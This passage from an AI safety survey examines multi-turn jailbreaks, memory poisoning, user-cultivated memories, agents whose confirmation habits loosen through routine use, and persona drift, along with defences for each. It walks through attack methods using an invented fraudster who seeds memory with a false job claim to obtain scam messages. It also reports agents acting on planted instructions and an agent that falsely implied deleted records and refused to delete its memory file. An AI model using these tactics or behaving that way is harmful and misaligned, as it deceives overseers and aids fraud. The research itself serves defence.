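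A similar calculation applies to circuit breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal processing. In earlier tests, a range of single-turn attacks succeeded against it an average of 3.8% of the time. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated escalating attacks succeeded. The attacker could use up to ten turns and take back ten messages, and twenty independent tries at 3.8% each would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The match is partly luck, since the two rates come from different tests and the researchers found that their automated judge sometimes disagreed with their own definition of success. Still, the number of tries seems to explain much of the drop in protection.

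Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the budget. They first ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, using each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. They also recounted successes with three judges instead of each attack's own judge. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5.

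| Attack | Original budget and judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last under the original conditions to second under the strict ones, while Foot-in-the-Door drops from second to last. A provider that relied on the original figures would have prioritized its defenses poorly. Even under strict conditions, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o.

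Requiring three judges to agree may undercount real successes, and a single lenient judge overcounts them. When Song and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83% of their conversations as successful and another 27%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the lenient judge 77% of the time and with the strict one only 13%. But the lenient judge also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. A success rate from one automated judge is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly for multi-turn attacks, which often end in a reply that is only partly harmful.

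### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If escalation works because of accumulated context, removing part of that context should make the attack fail. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and had the model answer the final message again. The reply was still harmful in 52.9% of cases, so the attack hadn't needed that exchange. The other 47.1% failed, but some of those failures may be chance, since a model's replies vary even when the history stays the same, and the researchers had chosen conversations that had already succeeded once.

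In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) sent only the attacker's last *k* messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. If the original conversation reached an attack score of *v* after *j* messages, its effective horizon is the smallest *k* for which the shortened version scores at least *v* − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Dividing the effective horizon by *j* gives the share of the messages needed to reach nearly the same score.

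For successful conversations of three to five turns, the average share was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger run, it was 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn conversations. In a two-turn conversation, the share can only be one half or one, so the averages of 0.73 and 0.68 for the two attack methods imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases. The horizons may be slightly underestimated, because the method tries several lengths and counts a short version even if it succeeds by chance.

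The attacker may still have needed the discarded messages to find the ones that remained. An attacker writes the fourth message after reading the replies to the first three. Suppose Nadia's first two approaches fail, and she learns from the refusals which part of her request causes them. She drops that part, and two messages later the model complies. Someone who replayed only those last two messages would get the same result, but Nadia couldn't have written them at the start. Wei and colleagues express the same reservation about their result.

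A persistent attacker's own memory may therefore matter more than the model's. Once a long search has produced a short sequence that works, the attacker can reuse it in a new chat or under a new account, even if the model has no history with them. If the provider bans the account after the search has succeeded, the attacker loses little because they still know the sequence.

### A separate weakness or a longer search

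Researchers disagree about what multi-turn results show. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues argue that spreading a harmful aim over several turns differs in kind from repeating or rephrasing a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much the attacker was allowed to search.

Some single-turn attacks work as well as conversations when given comparable resources. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one model to attack an AI agent. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns and at 73.1% with a single message and a larger text allowance. *M2S* (2025) condensed human multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and found that they could remain effective. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeatedly running one fixed strategy, with random variation, eventually worked about as well as preparing a different strategy for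 each run. We would expect these results if conversation is mainly a way of searching for an attack that works.

He et al. found evidence for both sides. Averaged over three models, the best single-turn method succeeded on 40.9% of requests, more than any of the four multi-turn methods that did not train an attacker in advance. But on gpt-oss-20b, the best defended of the three, no single-turn method exceeded 5.5%, while one of those multi-turn methods reached between 27% and 41%. This suggests that training can protect against single-turn attacks more thoroughly than multi-turn ones, so the distinction between them may matter most for well-defended models.

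The condensed jailbreaks also don't rule out an effect of context. A single message that summarises a whole conversation still gives the model the surrounding material, so its success shows that the number of turns doesn't matter much, but the material still might. Attackers could be using a gradual conversation to search for a context that weakens refusals, and that context would then be the reason the jailbreak works.

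An experiment could separate these effects by giving every attacker the same requests, model and number of messages, and varying only what carries over from one message to the next.

| | Attacker reads each reply | Attacker's messages fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing conversation | Context, feedback and attempts | Context and attempts |
| A new chat for every message | Feedback and attempts | Attempts only |

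Comparing the rows would measure the effect of context, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of feedback. Running each cell with one, five and twenty messages would show the effect of more attempts. Attackers would need to be free to write different messages for each cell, because a message meant for the middle of a conversation makes little sense alone. The researchers would also have to count any messages sent beforehand for training or selection, and use judges who don't know which cell a reply came from. Adding a condition with harmless conversation of the same length would help, since Kim and colleagues found that length alone can weaken refusals.

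The experiment would have to be fairly large, because with 159 requests per cell, a difference between 40% and 50% could still be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that researchers fix the number of attempts before they start and report results at that number.

Larger budgets and lenient judges probably account for much of the reported advantage of long conversations, but not all of it. The comparison with plain repetition is hard to explain by the number of attempts alone, even allowing for a lenient judge. Training on conversations also seems to help models resist multi-turn attacks. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples built from successful attacks, including the intermediate steps, and one multi-turn attack's success rate fell from 52% to 2% and another's from 47% to 16%. But the model also became more resistant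 to most of the single-turn attacks they tried, so this result doesn't settle the dispute.

### Denying the attacker useful feedback

Automated attackers depend on feedback. Most send each of the target model's replies to a judge model, which scores how close the reply comes to the harmful goal, and use the score to write the next message. Although the provider can't see or control the judge, it controls the replies being scored.

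*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to rewrite an assistant's replies so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to a judge. A second model checks that the original and rewritten versions imply each other. If they don't, the system tries again, up to five times. An attacker who mistakes a harmless reply for progress may build on an approach that isn't working, or may stop because the judge wrongly classified the attack as successful.

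They tested this on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests and the five attacks from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of the other defences they tried, a filter that checks each turn, lowered it only to 40.4%. They judged success by the model's original reply, so the misleading scores could not distort the result.

The protection was weaker when the attacker changed its methods:

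| Attacker's set-up, using X-Teaming | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Standard judge, attacker continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| Different scoring scale, GPT-4o as judge | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Different scoring scale, Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Different scoring scale, GPT-5.4 as judge | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Part of the benefit came from attackers who stopped too early, but more than half of it remained when they continued. Warning the judge that replies might have been rewritten hardly helped the attacker. The defence also worked against two attacks that search for a single successful message, so feedback matters even when an attack doesn't build up over a conversation. The success rate fell from 64% to 30% for one of these attacks and from 80% to 36% for the other.

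This protection makes replies to honest users worse and slower. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of ten, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Writing scores fell most, from 9.65 to 8.25, while coding scores did not fall. The true loss may be smaller, because a language model grades MT-Bench and the rewriter is meant to mislead such models. Results barely changed on a test of whether replies follow precise instructions, which does not need a language model to grade it.

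The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 tries on average in ordinary conversations, so a 400-token reply would take about three seconds longer. The user probably couldn't start reading until the check was complete. The rewritten replies would also distort scores from the judge models that developers often use to check the quality and safety of their own products.

Gong and colleagues expect the defence to fail against attackers who perfect their messages on another model first. It would probably also do little against Nadia, because she reads the replies herself and the rewriting preserves their meaning, so she can still tell a refusal from an answer. To prevent this, the provider would have to make refusals unclear, which would also leave honest users unsure whether the assistant had declined to help them.

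## Memory carried from one session to the next

Information from Nadia's old chats can affect a reply in a new one only if the system writes it to memory, keeps it there and retrieves it for the new session, and the model then uses it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured writing, retrieval and use separately, for false memories that an attacker had hidden in documents. If nothing happens to the item in storage, the chance that it influences a reply is

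P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

With GPT-5.5, when the later conversation was on a related topic, the three rates were 99.8%, 92% and 54%, which multiply to about 50%. When the topic was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory 6% of the time, and the model's replies never reflected it.

Models differ greatly in what they save to memory. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six models the same 108 documents containing planted items. Llama 4 Maverick saved something from every document, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from only six documents. Nadia doesn't have to rely on the assistant saving a planted item, because she can ask it to remember her job.

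Items can also change or multiply in storage. In Motwani's set-up, the system merged entries on the same topic every five sessions and kept the newest value, so a later claim could replace an earlier one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems and found that planted items spread in all of them. An agent that acted on a planted instruction might save a record of what it had done, and later searches could then find both the instruction and the record.

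To retrieve memories, many systems convert the request and each memory into a list of numbers and pick the memories whose numbers are most similar to the request's. This finds memories on the same topic, but it doesn't check whether they are true or whether they should affect the answer.

Influence can enter through these steps in four ways, which differ in who intends the effect.

| Case | Is the memory true? | Who intends the effect? |
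|---|---|---|
| True memories that mislead | Yes | Nobody |
| Memories a user cultivates | Sometimes | The user |
| Habits that loosen through routine use | It started from something true | Nobody |
| Memories planted by a third party | Usually not | An outsider |

### True memories that mislead

Suppose a user who often talks about hiking asks how to start a dangerous fire. A model without memory refuses, but a model that can see notes about the hiking trips may assume the question is about campfires and answer it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent legitimation, in which harmless personal facts lead a model to infer a harmless purpose and treat a harmful request as justified. The user in this case hasn't lied or tried to manipulate anything.

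PS-Bench, a test built to measure the effect, uses the long chat histories of ten fictional users. Each of five memory frameworks generated its own memories from these histories and retrieved three for every request. The harmful requests came from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, such as self-harm and financial crime. The baseline was the same model with the same prompt template but no information about the user.

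| Model | Attack success without memory | With memory, across five frameworks | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% | 69% to 102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% | 16% to 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% | 69% to 112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% | 62% to 158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% | 138% to 244% |

Memory raised the average attack success rate in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the baseline. The relative rise depends heavily on each model's starting rate. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest rise because it already had the highest rate without memory, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ended at about the same level from a much lower start. In financial crime, the category closest to Nadia's request, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5% to between 20% and 26%.

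Kim and colleagues' results suggested that a longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains. Guo and colleagues tested whether the content matters by adding five conversations on a single theme (irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness) to a user's history. On GPT-4o with one framework, attack success rose mainly for harmful requests that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell for the others. Every theme added the same number of conversations, so the amount of memory can't explain the difference, and the topical match seems to matter more.

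The wording of the request also matters. A separate model rewrote harmful requests to suit each user's life and manner, producing 1,986 tailored requests. These succeeded about as often as ordinary requests when the assistant had no memory, but much more often when it did. The rise was largest for a fictional user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one whose chats were mostly about daily routine.

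Retrieved memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of a harmful request closer to those of harmless requests, much as harmful examples did in the many-shot experiments. This is consistent with the model misreading the request's purpose, but it doesn't prove that the shift caused the model's answer.

The tests used isolated requests and partly synthetic histories, and the models are now old. But the results still show that a provider can't assume memory is safe just because everything in it is true and harmless.

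### Memories a user cultivates on purpose

If true facts can have this effect by accident, a user can try to produce it deliberately. Nadia's remark about training bank staff is an example. It contains nothing forbidden, so a filter that screens memories for harmful content is unlikely to reject it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied users who establish a harmless-looking role, hobby or project through ordinary conversation and later make a harmful request that fits it. They tested six models with four memory systems. They write that average attack success rose from 3.9% without memory to between 18.2% and 24.6% with it, depending on the memory system. But the rates they list for individual models average 3.1% without memory and 19% to 23% with it, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

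A comparison with Guo and colleagues' study, which used true memories and a different judge, also can't establish whether a cultivated memory works better than a true one. For GPT-4o-mini with three of the memory systems, the success rates in both studies round to 29.7%, 26.8% and 28.7%, but the memory-free rates were 2.5% in one study and 23.1% in the other. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to match so closely on all three rates yet differ so much on the baseline.

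The clearest evidence comes from newer models that the earlier study didn't include. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers without memory, but with memory it gave them for 17.5% to 22.0% of requests. GPT-5.1's rate rose from zero to between 11.2% and 14.0%. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests from new users may therefore be much less reliable with users it has notes about.

A model can be right to take a person's job into account. Suppose that, among people who ask for messages impersonating a bank, 80% of the honest ones have a note in memory saying they train bank staff, and only 10% of the fraudsters do. The note then cuts the odds of fraud by a factor of eight. But if fraudsters learn that the note helps and 80% of them acquire one, it no longer helps the model tell the two groups apart. A model that keeps giving the note the same weight will be wrong more and more often,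 even though the honest users' notes are as accurate as before.

### Habits that loosen through routine use

Agents can send emails and delete files, so they often ask the user to confirm first. A user in a hurry might tell an agent to send one email without asking for confirmation. If the agent saves this as a general preference, it may later make a payment without confirmation.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loosening in OpenClaw, the agent system that keeps files about its own character and duties. They generated 70 everyday conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese, and ran them with four models. After each conversation, they checked what the agent had changed in its long-term files.

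They scored every changed file from 0 to 3 on three kinds of loosening: asking for permission less, using tools more freely, and acting with fewer checks. A file's contribution to the total was

weight × (permission + tools + autonomy) / 3.

The weight was 3 for core files, such as the main memory and the agent's instructions, and 1 or 2 for less influential ones. A change to the main memory file with the highest score on all three counts would therefore add 9 to the total. Average totals for routine conversations ranged from 3.9 with Grok 4.20 to 6.7 with MiniMax M2.7. For three of the four models, the highest scores came from conversations in which the user gradually made the agent less likely to ask for confirmation.

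Xu and colleagues also made four versions of each conversation, each with a single planted instruction. Their scores averaged between 3.7 and 7.1, depending on the model and the type of instruction. Each version also contained the routine conversation, so the similar scores suggest that the planted instruction added little to the effect of the routine chat.

The score probably overstates the danger. When people reviewed 40 of the changes, the score flagged 87% of those they considered risky, but it also often flagged ones they considered minor. The researchers had also designed the conversations around patterns likely to cause loosening. Fifty conversations expanded from real users' chats produced lower but not negligible scores. The score also measures what the agent wrote, not what it later did.

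There is some evidence that memory affects an agent's later actions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether memories of everyday traits such as impatience changed the settings an agent chose for professional tasks, including approval steps, logging and the ability to undo a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose badly in 22.9% of cases without memory and 77% to 91% with it. A language model judged these choices, so the rates may be imprecise, but the gap is very large.

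Confirmation steps mainly protect the user, so Nadia would gain little by weakening them on her own account. The risk is greater when an agent works for an employer, because an employee could accidentally or deliberately weaken safeguards the employer relies on.

### Memories planted by a third party

In the fourth case, usually called memory poisoning, the assistant saves a false claim or an instruction from text that an outsider planted. The outsider doesn't need to be present when the memory takes effect.

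When the system retrieved a planted memory for a related task, agents in Pulipaka and colleagues' study acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. In manual trials on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, each assistant saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. Yang and colleagues followed agents through sequences of sessions and found that a single planted item, with no special tuning, affected at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, planted items influenced a smaller share of later tasks, and in one system they influenced none.

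Poisoning differs from Nadia's case because the user and the provider want the same thing. The user can inspect the memory and correct it, and the system can reasonably trust the user over an outside document. When the user has cultivated the memory, they are still the person best placed to correct the note, but they have little reason to do so because they wanted it there.

### Checking whether memory changed the reading

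Omar, another invented user, really does train bank staff to recognise fraud. His assistant has the same note about him as Nadia's has about her, and he asks it for realistic examples of messages that pretend to be from a bank. A good defence would let the assistant help Omar but not Nadia.

Guo and colleagues had the agent check, before it answered, for retrieved memories that might make a harmful request look acceptable. The agent kept the memories but added a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a safety-critical request. They tested this on GPT-4o-mini with three frameworks and measured usefulness with LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, scored here out of 100.

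| Framework | Attack success before | Attack success after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

The reminder reduced the attack success rate by an average of about 27% in relative terms. The loss of recall was negligible for two frameworks but substantial for A-Mem. With MemOS and MemU, the attack success rate fell below the 23.1% measured without memory, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general, as well as cancelling the effect of memory.

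The reminder removes the one fact that supports Omar's request, so if the model would refuse a stranger, it should now refuse him too. The recall test can't detect this drawback because it covers only facts from old conversations and includes no risky requests from people with a good reason.

A milder version could compare the model's answers with and without the note. If both are acceptable, the note is harmless. If the model would help only because of the note, the provider could ask for better evidence of the user's job. This would give Omar an extra step instead of a refusal, but the model would have to answer some requests twice.

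### Recording where a memory came from

Another defence labels each memory with its source, or provenance. Motwani tested this with a simulated office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. The system marked what the user said as trusted and anything the model had saved after reading an outside document as untrusted. One version only showed the model these labels. The other also enforced them in the software around the model, so an untrusted memory could not trigger an action until the user confirmed it.

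| Model | Planted items that succeeded, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user, no defence | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
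| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

The last two columns come from runs with no attacker. Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, while enforcement protected all six but added a moderate burden. Most of that burden came from genuine facts that arrived by email, such as a supplier's new bank details, because the user had to confirm each one. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these results suggest.

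A system can also rank memories by provenance, so that those from trusted sources come first. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this ranking against plain false statements. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced accuracy on a recall test from 85% to 30%. A content filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions rejected none of the 360 false statements, since a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

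This ranking penalised memories from outside, so one could rank above a trusted memory only if it was more similar to the question by a set margin. The default margin was 0.175, but the false statements had an advantage of about 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. A larger penalty widened the margin to roughly 0.54, and accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% in a test where most outside material was harmless. When the correct answer came from outside, however, accuracy fell to 4% because the ranking shut out nearly everything from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside material instead of lowering its score, but has not tested this.

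In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) use language models to judge each memory by both its source and its content, before saving it and again when retrieving it. Planted memories changed the behaviour of undefended agents about 60% of the time. The strictest version of the defence reduced this to below 12% on three models and to 20% on a small Llama model, while a measure of answer accuracy fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defence, who might do better.

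All these labels record the channel a memory came through, not whether it is true. Motwani's system treats the user's statements as trusted, and Torres and colleagues give the user the highest score for source trust. Nadia's false job claim and Omar's true one would therefore both get the best available label. This labeling makes sense when the danger comes from outside documents, but it doesn't protect against the user.

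Provenance would help more if the label distinguished a user's claims from facts that someone else had confirmed. The assistant could accept Omar's word when choosing examples for a spreadsheet lesson but require confirmation from his employer before writing convincing scam messages. Nadia could still make the same claim, but the label would mark it as unconfirmed.

### Retrieving less and forgetting sooner

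A system can also keep a memory but withhold it from requests where it doesn't belong. Zhang and colleagues built a small neural network called MemGate that does this during retrieval. It takes the numerical representations of the request and a memory, and produces a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each component of the memory's representation. The system multiplies each component by its number in the mask, then ranks memories by how similar their masked representations are to the request's. Training teaches the network to weaken the features that make an unsuitable memory look relevant.

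With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, MemGate cut attack success from 16.8% to 4.4%, close to the 2.5% rate without memory. The LoCoMo recall score rose from 38.9 to 40.8, probably because fewer irrelevant memories reached the model. The typical search took 0.12 seconds longer. On these measures, MemGate has the smallest trade-off of the defences.

But the mask depends only on the request and the memory. If Omar and Nadia have the same note and make the same request, MemGate must either withhold the note in both cases or show it in both. The tests of usefulness covered preferences, profiles and recall, but none involved a user whose background justified a risky request. A gate that has learned to withhold notes about a user's job when a request is dangerous might score well on these tests and still fail Omar whenever his job justifies a risky request.

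Expiry deletes a memory after a fixed time. In Motwani's tests, memories from outside documents expired after 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them. This removed planted items but also genuine facts that the user still needed. With no attacker present, the model failed to find a correct detail in between 1% and 7% of requests, either because the detail had expired or the model had never saved it. Applying expiry only to exact copies of outside text had no effect, because the attack survived in the model's own notes.

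An expiry date on job notes would inconvenience Omar and Nadia equally, since each could state the job again. Expiry seems better suited to loosened habits. For example, permission to skip one confirmation could lapse when the task ends, and a user who wanted a permanent change could ask for it.

### Asking the user to review changes

Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, compares an agent's files before and after each conversation and reverses changes that look risky. With three models voting on each change, the average harm score fell from between 4.4 and 6.4 to at most 0.14, at a cost of less than half a cent per conversation. But the system also reversed between 49% and 61% of harmless changes, which would remove much of the benefit of giving an assistant memory.

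Xu and colleagues suggest showing suspicious changes to the user instead of reversing them automatically. This would save many useful notes, but it would require frequent questions and depend on how carefully people answer them. In Motwani's simulation with Llama 4 Maverick, no planted item succeeded if the user rejected every bad confirmation request. If the user approved 10% of them, 4.7% of planted items succeeded, and if the user approved half, 15.3% did. User carelessness mattered much less with models that seldom proposed acting on an untrusted memory.

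Having users review saved notes works well against an outsider because the user can recognise a false bank account. It may work less well against loosened habits, since a user who finds confirmations annoying may be happy to approve a note that removes them. It does nothing against a cultivated memory, because Nadia would gladly confirm that she trains bank staff.

Omar would confirm his note too, so a defence that uses only the note, its source and the current request still can't distinguish him from Nadia. To tell them apart, the provider needs information that Nadia can't write herself, such as confirmation from an employer or its own record of her first refused request.

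The assistant can still give Omar some help without deciding whether to believe him. It could write examples with the warning signs marked and explained, which would suit a training course and be less useful to a fraudster. Nadia could remove the markings and keep the text, so the examples would also have to be short and generic. If Omar needs polished, ready-to-send messages, his job may well justify the request, but the note alone isn't good enough evidence that he has that job.

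## Personas and long-running agents under sustained pressure

Nadia's notes affect what the model takes her to be, and a long relationship can also affect the persona it presents to her. Persona drift is a gradual change from a model's usual persona that nobody has openly asked for.

Role-play differs from persona drift because the user asks for it. If Nadia wants to practise a phone call, the assistant can play a nervous bank customer and still follow its rules. In a persona-based jailbreak, the user assigns a role to get around those rules, for instance by telling the model in a single message that it is a criminal with no scruples. Persona drift can happen without such a message and without anyone wanting it, and the resulting persona may be harmless.

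### Measuring distance from the usual persona

A language model's layers represent each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's usual persona from the others it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download but were not among the strongest models of the time.

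They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. With five versions of the instructions for every role, this produced 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that fitted. They averaged the activations of the model's ordinary answers in the same way. The Assistant Axis is then

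*v* = (average for ordinary answers) − (average for fully played roles).

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the ordinary answers. In all three models, this direction was roughly the same as *v*. Consultants and reviewers were towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other, and the three models arranged the roles very similarly. Personas inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the usual assistant.

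To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations to get *h*, then calculate ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding the results. A higher total means the reply is closer to the usual persona.

The axis also influences what the models do. Persona-based jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions directly. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations during these jailbreaks made harmful answers much rarer. The models then usually stayed on the subject and gave a harmless answer, and seldom refused outright.

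### Which conversations cause drift

To see how a model moves along the axis, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They repeated this with three different models as the user. The three models being tested stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding and writing. They all moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

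The content of the user's latest message mattered most, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Drift in a conversation may therefore come more from what the user is now asking for than from a lasting change in the model.

This would also explain why a model can recover. In one conversation, the user opened with a jailbreak telling Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and Qwen's replies moved back into the usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

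If persona drift depends mostly on the latest message, it may not carry over into a new session unless stored memory brings back the old subject or tone. But a user who talks about loneliness every evening sends the same kind of message each time, so the drift could recur daily even without memory. Lu and colleagues did not test the effect of memory.

Distance from the usual persona makes harmful answers more likely, but it predicts them only roughly. The researchers gave Qwen 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Across the models, the correlation between an opening's distance on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular role mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

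Some of the worst replies came in conversations where the user wanted nothing forbidden. When a simulated user told Qwen that relatives were worried about the user's theories of AI consciousness, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama encouraged a simulated user who had stopped wanting to talk to other people and was showing signs of suicidal thinking.

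Nadia instead asks for examples, edits and checklists, and requests like these kept the models close to their usual persona. A patient fraudster might therefore get harmful help from a model that hasn't drifted.

### Capping and reminders

Activation capping prevents a model from moving too far from its usual persona. At selected layers, the system replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

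where τ is the lowest position on the axis that the system allows. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If a reply's position is 3, it is 2 too low, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises it to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average position of the model's ordinary answers. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap, Qwen gave more measured replies about AI consciousness, and both models encouraged isolated users to seek support from other people.

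After a 60% cut, a jailbreak that worked 65% to 89% of the time would still work about 26% to 35% of the time. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests on which they report the improvement, so the improvement might be smaller on new tests. None of the ability tests covered fiction or role-play, where a model has good reason to leave its usual persona. A cap also does nothing when the position is already high, so it would probably not stop Nadia.

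A simpler approach is periodic grounding, which intervenes at intervals during a conversation to keep the model from building on unsupported claims. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested it in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They wrote nine artificial users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction about the model's persona, and one with neither. Two language models then scored how far the assistant had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

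Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The reported *p*-value of 0.0078 implies that at least eight of the nine users had a lower score with grounding. Periodic grounding and the single instruction differed by only 0.03 points on average, so the pilot gives no evidence that repeating the reminder helps. Twelve turns may be too few for an early instruction to lose its effect. The sample is also tiny, and the judges may have been able to tell the conditions apart, since a simple program identified the condition from the assistant's style in 56% of cases, compared with 33% by chance.

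### Two weeks of pressure on agents with memory

A chat assistant usually has one user at a time, while an agent may answer to an owner and also deal with many other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with agents built on OpenClaw. The agents had stored memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines, and they could edit their own instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 working with them and trying to make them fail.

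The study shows that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers looked for failures, reported the most instructive ones, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. For example, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before someone found a way that worked.

In one case, an agent called Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name or the whole list, which would have been a proportionate remedy. Alex dismissed the offer as inadequate and made further demands.

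| Alex's demand | Ash's response |
|---|---|
| Show the full document | Showed it |
| Delete every researcher's name from memory | Removed names, email addresses and descriptions of their research from its files |
| Show the memory file | Showed only a record of what it had removed |
| Delete the whole memory file | Offered to do so, then refused |
| Leave the server | Agreed, and then refused to respond to other users |

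Another researcher noticed that Ash could still identify Alex. Ash had deleted the names from its stored memory, but they remained in the current session's context. Since Ash had said the record was gone, this looked like a lie and gave Alex another grievance to use.

Ash kept refusing to delete the memory file, even when Alex offered forgiveness in return and another agent argued that a memory wipe would not end Ash's identity. Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour when its owner, Chris, stepped in. Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

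Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this pressure effective. Ash had done something wrong and had no standard for deciding when it had done enough to make amends. The intervention by Ash's owner, Chris, worked, but Ash may have complied with Chris as readily as it had with Alex, so this doesn't show that Ash had learned to judge Alex's demands.

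### Suspicion that disappears or spreads

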